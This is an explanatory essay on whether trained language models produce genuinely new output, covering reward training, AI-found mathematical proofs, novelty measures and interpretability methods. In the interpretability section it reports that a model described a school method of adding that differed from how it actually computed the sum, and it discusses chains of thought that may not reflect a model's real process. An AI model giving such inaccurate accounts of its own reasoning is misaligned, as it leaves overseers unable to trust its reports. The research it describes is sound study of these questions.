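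In 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested this with invented functions that change strings of letters. If one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter, applying both to "cat" gives "tac" and then "tacc". They found that reward training on combinations could teach a model new skills. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same 24 functions and added ten ways of connecting them. Reward training substantially improved accuracy on combinations of different depths, although the model received a reward only for the final string.

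*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to mathematics by joining two problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. The researchers then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights solved 40.3% of these after ordinary reward training and 69.4% after training that included the joined problems. A model with 30 billion weights went from 58.5% to 78.4% in the same comparison. The models had learned to handle longer chains than they had practised, although these averages don't show whether the base models could have done so with many attempts.

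Models seem to need practice on combined tasks to learn how separate skills interact. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared the two kinds of training on five common ways of organising data in a program, and found that practising the skills separately was not enough.

The shape of a combination also affects how easily models learn it. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. An expression such as (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) divides evenly into two small tasks, while 1 + (2 × (3 + 4)) nests one task inside another on the right. After reward training, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised with and use expressions with unfamiliar shapes. They learned the evenly divided expressions first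 and still struggled with those nested on the right.

There is much less evidence that reward training gives language models completely new strategies. *OMEGA* (2025) tested three kinds of mathematical progress that resemble Boden's three kinds of creativity. Reward training often raised accuracy on a single skill above 69%, but this improvement only sometimes carried over to problems that combined skills. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new approach.

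*Select and Improve* (2026) points to a possible reason. Each of its models first learned to solve arithmetic problems modulo 11 by working forwards, by working backwards, or by choosing between the two at random. Reward training then taught the models that chose at random to pick the better method for each kind of problem. Models that knew only one method did not discover the other. They improved on somewhat longer problems, but then levelled off at about 60% if they worked forwards and 50% if they worked backwards.

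By 2026, the dispute had shifted to how much reward training adds and under what conditions. Even some researchers who think it mainly draws out existing abilities accept that long training can add to them. The published tests mostly use fairly small models whose base versions are available for comparison. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would take a model beyond its base version. They also suggested that models might learn more if they could act repeatedly in an environment and see the results, as game-playing programs do, instead of receiving a single score for a finished answer.

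## Can a network with fixed weights produce something new?

Language models can also act repeatedly and see the results after training. Their weights stay fixed, but their input changes to include their own words and what other programs send back. People who think a network only stores knowledge deny that this can produce anything new, while those who think training creates something new place its origin there. A third possibility is that some of what is new arises while the model is in use.

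Fixed weights don't imply a fixed set of outputs. A program of a few lines can print the digits of π for as long as its computer runs, including digits nobody has calculated before. Whether a network can do something similar depends partly on how people run it.

### Choosing less likely words

The code that picks each word can make unusual words more or less likely. It raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is a number called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

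new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose the network assigns three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. A high temperature produces more varied text but more mistakes. If one word in 1,000 is a mistake that invalidates a proof, a 200-word proof contains no such mistake 82% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the rate is one in 100.

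Sampling makes a network's output varied, but it doesn't separate good surprises from bad ones. Budd and Scarfe quote some rather pretty lines of verse by GPT-2, taken from a long list of samples that they call almost entirely junk. They argue that if a person has to sift through a thousand outputs to find one worth keeping, whatever is interesting in it comes from the person.

### Disturbing the weights

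An older proposal put the randomness inside the network and used a second network to select among its outputs. Stephen Thaler patented this arrangement in the United States in *Device for the autonomous generation of useful information* (1997). The first network learns a field, and the device then disturbs it more and more, for example by adding noise to its weights or removing connections. The second network, trained to recognise useful outputs, monitors what the first produces and can send signals back to change what it produces next. Decades after this patent, Thaler sought others that named a later system, DABUS, as the inventor.

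Thaler's example is a network trained on pictures of animals. It produces an ordinary cow or bird when disturbed slightly, and a flying cow when disturbed more. In another example, the device designs cars, and the second network looks for one that costs less than $25,000 and gets at least 30 miles per gallon.

Thaler wrote that the outputs of a disturbed network are generally combinations of what it learned in training, which is Boden's combinational creativity. He claimed that his advance was to have a machine select the good ones, which a human operator had always done before. But someone still has to train the second network to distinguish good car designs from bad ones. The noise contains no information about cars, so whatever makes a design sensible must come from the two trained networks. Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, calls the method "vastly more powerful" than programs that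 imitate evolution, but its summary gives no measurements to support this.

### Working in steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it produces each word. Writing down intermediate results allows more operations, because each result becomes part of the input to the next pass. To multiply 37 by 48, a model can write that 37 × 40 is 1,480, that 37 × 8 is 296, and that the total is 1,776. Each line needs only a little calculation. A model can also write down an idea, check it, and try another if it fails. Training with rewards has made models more likely to write very long chains of this kind before they answer.

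Budd and Scarfe, following the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, argue that these chains imitate the way people write about thinking and may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. They cite a finding that training on incorrect or incomplete chains still improves a model. That is a good reason not to read a chain as a faithful report of the computation. But it doesn't show that the written steps contribute nothing to the answer, and it has no bearing on whether the answer is right, just as the validity of a proof doesn't depend on how its author came to write it.

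### Proposing and checking

If a computer can check an answer, a model can make thousands of attempts and people need to look only at the ones that pass. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) used this idea to search for mathematical constructions. As Budd and Scarfe describe AlphaEvolve, it repeats a cycle:

1. A search program puts some of the best computer programs found so far into a prompt.
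2. Language models with fixed weights write altered versions of them.
3. A checking program runs each new version and scores the result.
4. The search program keeps the high scorers for the next prompt.

FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. According to Budd and Scarfe, nobody had previously beaten Strassen's method with one that also works on larger tables split into blocks. For 64 × 64 tables, the new method takes 48³ = 110,592 multiplications, while Strassen's takes 49³ = 117,649.

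People chose these problems and wrote the scoring programs. The search program selected which attempts to build on. Budd and Scarfe accept that mathematicians have learned something new from such systems, and they credit much of this to the checker, because it ties the model's output to the actual problem.

The checker adds at most about 10 bits of information each time it picks the best of 1,000 candidates. Over 100 rounds, that comes to about 1,000 bits, enough to specify about 150 characters from an alphabet of 100. If the language models had typed characters at random, no checker could have found a long working program in any practical number of rounds. Most of the information needed to specify the program must have come from the models' tendency to propose promising changes and from the program that people gave them to start with.

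### Open problems in mathematics

It can be hard to tell whether a proof is new, even though proofs are easier to judge than poems. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, pointed out that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution.

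Stronger evidence came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove it.

The most carefully documented test is a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI. Bloom chose its 68 problems from the 652 open problems on his site for their interest and difficulty (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved two problems, and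 the other four models solved none.

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups, but these attempts don't count towards its score. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
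| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts were cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000 because the model never solved most of the problems. Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder than ordinary mathematics. OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the ordinary-language version could cite a deep theorem that had to be proved from scratch in Lean.

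These five solutions are about as clearly new as an output can be. None of the 68 problems had a known solution as of August 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives June 2026 as the latest published training-data cutoff of any model tested. The weights didn't change during an attempt, and the model had no internet access.

The model had a lot of help. Erdős posed the problems, Bloom picked them, and other people, or software they directed, translated them into Lean. The surrounding program let the model run code, keep notes and hand parts of the work to copies of itself. It also supplied algebra software and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate checker accepted or rejected the finished proof. None of these contained the solutions, though the papers presumably contained many of the ideas the solutions used.

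### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a far larger collection, announced as *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It contained 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Exceptions included a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture and a paper on the Riemann zeta function that people had edited for readability.

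OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can check the proofs but not how much help the model had. They also can't work out a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant. Sutherland wants it to release the failures as well.

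Checking has gone slowly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half the results were released without full verification. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks the rest may include some serious errors.

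Even a Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true. People still have to confirm that the statement matches the problem and judge whether the result matters. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked through 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems.

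Epoch AI's list of 68 problems may be the most useful outside check so far. By 29 October, people or machines had solved 17 of them, and many of the solutions were in OpenAI's release. An independent expert had picked these problems as important before OpenAI published anything about them.

Several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the problems, since a few were oddly specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model found some of its own problems, which AlphaZero never did.

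### Whose discovery?

Prior human work complicates most of these claims. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments at a cost of roughly $2,000, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then put them into Lean. OpenAI said at first that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

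A model can also pick up ideas that nobody has published. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that two outside mathematicians with unpublished research on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this.

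Biology had a similar dispute that month. Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, September 2026). A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, September 2026).

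If the group is right, searching Claude's training data could mislead, because the discovery might be missing from the data but already known to the user who gave it to the model. The case resembles the girl in Boden's example, who compares sleep to mending a sleeve after an adult has mentioned the key ideas. Claude might still have added something, but it would take a full record of what the group typed and what the model worked out from it to show how much. Epoch AI's tests are easier to interpret because the model worked offline with a known library, and Epoch AI has published transcripts of some attempts.

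Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### How new is ordinary text?

The usual way to measure novelty in everyday writing is to search the training text for the same sequences of words. Budd and Scarfe cite a study that scored texts by how easily they could be rebuilt from snippets found elsewhere. Professional writers and historical figures scored as more original than ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Training on human feedback made the models score as less original.

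People who doubt that a network with fixed weights can produce something new cite work by Timothy Nguyen, who wrote just under 400 simple rules for guessing the next word from the words before it. At least one rule matched the model's prediction 78% of the time for a small model trained on children's stories, and 68% of the time for a larger model trained on Wikipedia. But the rules don't explain which of them will match in a given case. The match rates therefore don't rule out new output, just as a person could write a good story while choosing four words in five from a list of 400 suggestions.

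Matching words can also miss copying. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The physician called on the attorney" have no two-word sequence in common, although they describe the same event. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compared texts by meaning instead. They used SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose entire training text is public. A separate network turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers found the most similar passage in the training text. They then divided by the typical similarity for human writing that the models hadn't seen:

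calibrated score = similarity of the model's text / median similarity of human text

If a model's passage has a similarity of 0.66 to the training data and human passages typically have 0.60, the score is 1.1. A score of 1 means the model's text is no closer to the training data than a person's typically is.

When SmolLM continued human documents, it scored about 1 for novelty, and SmolLM2 scored slightly lower. Without a document to continue, both models stayed closer to their training text, especially in short passages, so some of the novelty seems to come from the user's text. Davydov and colleagues found that the models drew on training text over longer stretches than word matching had suggested.

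Further training to follow instructions made the models' text more novel in meaning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that human feedback made writing less original, because the two studies used different models, kinds of training and measures. A low similarity score also doesn't show that a text is good, since nonsense can easily score low too. Davydov and colleagues therefore counted only correct answers when they compared kinds of task.

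### Models that invent alike

Text can be very different from everything in the training data and still be what any other model would have written. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) asked models to connect unrelated things and invent something from the connection. The latest version covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra. Given a blue whale and a mattress, one model linked them because both have a covering that hosts small creatures. Vacuum cleaners remove dust mites from mattresses, so the model invented a drone that removes barnacles from whales.

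The 75 people who tried the same tasks scored below nearly every model and tended to explore different ideas from the models. But one in five of the models' inventions shared at least two invented properties with another model's invention for the same item. Models from the same company were 2.3 times as likely to repeat each other as models from different companies, perhaps because a company trains its models on similar data in similar ways. An invention like the whale-grooming drone may therefore look more original alone than beside the answers of 34 other models.

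### The case that output stays derivative

Budd and Scarfe argue that language models remain derivative even when their output is new. They think a language model, like an image generator, produces something new only because it does its training task imperfectly. They compare it to someone who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and gets it wrong. The result would be a new book, but a shallow kind of creation.

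Budd and Scarfe set two conditions for an idea to originate in a system. The system must produce ideas of that sort systematically, which rules out a monkey that types *Hamlet* by chance. It must also understand where its materials come from well enough to extend them deliberately. They don't think the user's prompt fully explains the output, since image generators given strings of random characters can still make surprising pictures. But they think language models understand only the surface of their training text.

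The argument from failed copying explains where novelty comes from but is little help in judging its worth. Natural selection works on copying errors too. Astra's attempts also meet the first condition for at least two of Erdős's problems, which it solved all ten times. The second condition is harder to test. The August results that reused other people's ideas without proper credit are what one would expect from a system with a poor grasp of where ideas come from. But Budd and Scarfe were writing in January 2026, four months before the disproof about unit distances, when they could still quote Buzzard as saying that reasoning models had told mathematicians nothing profound.

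Another criticism is that scoring a network's predictions one word at a time during training can give it little practice at planning. In *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple puzzles with many right answers. In one, the network learns who is whose parent in a set of families, then has to name two siblings followed by their parent, in a combination it hasn't seen. The natural method is to think of a parent first and then pick two of the children. But during training the network sees the correct siblings before it predicts the parent, so it can look the parent up without planning. Networks trained to predict several words together produced more answers that were both valid and new.

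A model that writes out a plan before it answers can work out the parent first, and reward training scores whole answers rather than single words. This may be partly why recent models have done better than the puzzle results would suggest. The puzzles are also much simpler than research mathematics, so they expose a weakness in the training method but don't show how much it limits a large model.

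Knowing a subject may also limit a model's ability to produce new ideas about it. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made small language models ignorant of one subject, such as vaccination or dental hygiene, and then asked them to solve problems in it. These models' ideas were more novel and more useful than those of the same kinds of model with ordinary training. Telling an ordinary model to pretend that it had never heard of the subject didn't work as well. The researchers then had a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, develop the ideas into full proposals. They had to instruct it to stick to the idea it was given, because otherwise it kept returning to conventional approaches.

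## How much of a trained network can be explained?

An output alone often cannot show whether a network copied it, combined it from known parts or worked it out. Examining the inside of the network, or its training, might help. According to the training claim, nobody can fully explain how the weights produce their answers. Anyone with a copy of a trained network's weights can read every number and repeat every calculation, but Millière and Buckner argue that even a complete mathematical description of a language model would not by itself explain what it does in a particular case.

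The phrase "cannot be explained" also mixes up three questions:

- What do the weights compute? An answer describes the steps from an input to an output.
- Which training data caused a behaviour? An answer picks out examples without which the network would have behaved differently.
- Why did this training run reach these weights? An answer says why training settled on one method when others would also have fitted the examples.

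Researchers can answer one of these questions and still know little about the others. Nanda and colleagues worked out almost exactly how their network adds, but that did not explain why it used frequency 14 rather than 15.

### Tracing a single answer

Most units in a language model respond to many unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. Studying the units one at a time therefore explains little. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, got round this by replacing part of the model with something easier to read. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps behind one answer to one prompt:

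1. Train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The substitute has a very large number of units, called features, and its loss penalises both inaccurate output and having many features active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, it had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
2. Run the original model on a prompt. Copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, and hold them fixed. Add a correction wherever the substitute's output is wrong, so that the final answer matches exactly.
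3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. Remove the features that matter least to the answer. This typically cuts their number to a tenth and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. Label each remaining feature by reading texts that activate it, and group similar features together.
6. Suppress or strengthen these groups in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

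The calculation in the third step is simple:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Suppose a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature for naming capitals has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.3 to the same feature. Multiplying each activity by its connection gives contributions of 1.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.1. The contributions add up this way only because the researchers hold the attention patterns and some rescaling factors fixed.

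### A capital, a rhyme and a sum

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used the intermediate step rather than relying only on a memorised answer, although the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The weights contained both facts, which people already knew, and a way of combining them.

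The second case was a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

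Lindsey and colleagues call this planning. It suggests that a network can learn to choose a later word in advance, even though most of its training scores one word at a time. The sibling puzzles of Nagarajan and colleagues had made this seem difficult. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. The substitute may have lacked the right features for the others, or the model may not always plan.

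To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used what amounts to a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations in its training text, and learned to do them separately.

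The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text with no written sum. The model used it, for example, to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is always 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The claim that networks only store knowledge fits the table of single-digit sums, which people supplied many times, but it explains less about how the model came to combine the table with a rough estimate or use it in citations.

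### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Much of what is missing involves attention. Haiku was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that features marking B as the correct answer had led to the choice, but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on one part of the prompt rather than another.

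The corrections hide other steps. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for malicious code, written with scrambled spelling, which Haiku refused. Nearly everything in the graph for the scrambled words was a correction, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Labels can also be wrong. At first the researchers thought the feature for 6 plus 9 meant "a sum ending in 5", because of the text that followed it. They discovered the mistake only because they could test the feature on every sum of two numbers below 100. No such test exists for a feature that seems to represent a harmful request, for example. Features can be narrower than their labels suggest, too. Of all the features that seemed to mean "say 'during'", none was active on all twelve prompts that Haiku completed with that word.

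Ameisen and colleagues measured these gaps on a smaller, 18-layer model. Without corrections, the substitute gave the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts, after they left out words that were too easy to predict. In one graph, features accounted for 80% of the influence on the answer by a lenient measure and 61% by a stricter one, and corrections made up the rest. The graphs predicted the effect of changing a feature fairly well one layer later, but the errors grew over further layers.

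These figures describe single answers, not the share of a whole model that anyone can explain. A person still needs an hour or two to understand a typical graph. The figures show that people can explain some answers from a commercial language model, at least partly, but nobody can yet explain most of them.

### Words in reserve

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, can examine any prompt more quickly but reveals less about the steps the model takes. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words the model becomes more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text, because of the numbers in a middle layer.

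To build the lens, the researchers measured how a small change in each number in the middle layer affected the numbers in the final layer. Suppose a change of 0.1 raises a final number by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The effects per unit of change are 3 and 1, and the average is 2. They averaged such effects over 1,000 texts, which removes whatever is peculiar to a single text. Leaving out some rescaling, the score for every word in the vocabulary is then

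word scores = output weights × average effects × numbers in the middle layer

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five while introspecting, the top-ranked words in its middle layers included "halfway" and "done". Neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had recognised a bug in a program or the biological function of a protein before it wrote anything about them.

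The researchers also suppressed the parts of the model's internal activity that the lens picks out. The model still wrote fluently but did worse on more complex reasoning, so these parts seem to carry intermediate results. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them to the thoughts that people can describe and use deliberately, rather than to the brain activity that controls posture or breathing. The comparison is only about what these parts do, and the paper takes no position on whether the model experiences anything.

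The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable, and it does not pick out most of the model's features. It can show that "halfway" is ready for use, but not how the model worked out that it was halfway. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a modest start on independent checks.

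### From an answer back to the data

A perfect account of what the weights compute would still not say which examples had put the computation there. The direct way to find out is to remove an example, repeat the training and see what changes. Doing this for each of billions of examples is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

estimated change in output = output slope × (1 / curvature) × example slope

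The output slope is how fast the output changes with the weights, and the example slope is how fast the loss on the removed example changes with them. The curvature is how fast the slope of the total loss changes with the weights. Where the curvature is high, removing an example changes the weights less because the remaining examples constrain the weights more strongly.

The one-weight network from earlier shows how well this works. After training on both examples (input 1 with the answer 3, input 2 with the answer 5), it has a weight of 2.6 and gives 10.4 for input 4. At that weight, the output slope for input 4 is 4, the curvature of the loss is 10, and the slope of the loss is −0.8 for the first example and 0.8 for the second.

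| Example removed | Estimated output for input 4 | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.4 − 0.32 = 10.08 | 10 |
| Second | 10.4 + 0.32 = 10.72 | 12 |

The first estimate is good. The second has the right direction but is much too small, because the second example supplied most of the curvature and the formula doesn't account for the drop in curvature when that example is removed. In a large training set, a single example has little effect on the curvature, so this error matters less.

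The curvature, however, is a table with an entry for every pair of weights. For a network with 7 billion weights, that is about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to use simplified versions of the table.

### Procedures rather than answers

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they solve problems. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked a sample of 5 million training documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their influence on each of the model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones.

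For the factual questions, the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, it appeared there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A partial search of the documents in the sample did find at least one of the steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but not among the 500 most influential.

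The documents that were influential for mathematics questions more often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or program for calculating slopes in 16 of 20 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even when the numbers were different. Most pairs of factual questions had no such connection.

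Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models solved these problems by applying procedures learned from many documents, not by looking up answers. This is a problem for both sides of the dispute, because a store of answers could not behave this way, but people had already written the procedures down. For calculating slopes, the training data supplied the method, and training enabled the network to use it on new numbers. In the modular addition experiments, by contrast, no example stated the trigonometric method.

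The study has several limits. Ruis and colleagues ignored the later training that taught the models to follow instructions, and their calculations covered only the feed-forward weights. They sampled a small part of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. They think that unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were so relevant. They also tested questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. But some of the connection between mathematical questions seemed to come from how the model set out its steps.

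### Do the scores find the right documents?

In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured data, and compared the gradients. Their measure is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Different questions with similar answer formats scored about 0.4, while the same questions in different kinds of format scored about 0. A method that looks for similar gradients could therefore pick out documents with the same layout and miss those on the same subject.

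Kim and colleagues studied examples of the kind used in fine-tuning, and note that tracing a model's answers to its general training text is a different problem. Their result makes the control questions in the earlier study by Ruis and colleagues much more important. It doesn't refute that study, which also used a more elaborate method that accounts for curvature.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) made the most direct check of influence functions so far in *Under the Influence*. They removed every sentence of a certain kind from the training text, such as those with "himself" or "herself" in a particular grammatical role, and trained a second model on the rest. If only the original model preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", it must have learned this from the removed sentences, so a good influence function should rank them highly. They repeated the test with other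 points of grammar and with facts, on models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property in question, and the results varied with the property, model size and approximation method. Sindlinger and colleagues also point out that influence functions assume training has reached the lowest point of the loss, which it rarely does in a large network. Even exact retraining can be misleading, because removing one example may change the result less than using a different random seed would.

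Other comparisons differ on which method is best. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a simple keyword search finds the relevant documents better than gradient methods on some tests and worse on others. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of these methods is to explain why examples mattered, since the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

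A model may also learn a behaviour without direct examples of it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a model's training text. The model still learned that such phrases are acceptable, apparently from related constructions. It isn't clear how often this happens, because another study that year taught models invented words and found that they learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones. When it does happen, the ability depends on many sentences together, so it can't properly be attributed to any one of them.

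### How a method takes shape

A record of every training step fully explains why a run reached its weights, but it isn't helpful. A useful explanation would show why training produced a particular method rather than another, and why it did so at that point. Researchers can do this best for circuits they already understand.

A good example is the induction circuit, which helps a language model continue a pattern. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate it with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The circuit then predicts "Sally", the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". One part of the network labels each word with the word before it, and another searches for a word whose label matches the current word.

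In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found that such circuits form during a short period early in training, when the loss briefly falls faster and the model becomes much better at using earlier text. The circuits may form suddenly because neither part helps much with this task without the other. Until both have begun to form, improving one hardly lowers the loss, so gradient descent improves each part slowly. After that, improving one part makes the other more useful.

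Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, gives a more general account of why learning goes through stages. It starts from the fact that many different weights can give nearly the same outputs. An ideal learner that considered every setting of the weights would favour the type of solution with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of training examples, the loss is an average per example, and λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. A solution has a low λ if its weights can change a lot without raising the loss much.

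Suppose a rough solution has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10, and an accurate one has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 100. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 179 and 791, so the rough solution is preferred. With a million examples, they are about 110,138 and 101,382, so the accurate one is preferred. The theory therefore predicts jumps from simple, approximate solutions to more accurate and complex ones as the number of examples grows.

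In 2024 Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of a small two-layer language model and used turning points in the estimates to divide training into stages. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then common longer phrases, and then the two parts of the induction circuit. Estimating λ can detect a change before anyone knows what to look for. But the researchers needed other tests to find out what had formed, because λ does not show this. The theory also describes an ideal learner that receives more and more data, and it is not obvious how well the theory applies to SGD, which moves from one setting of the weights to the next.

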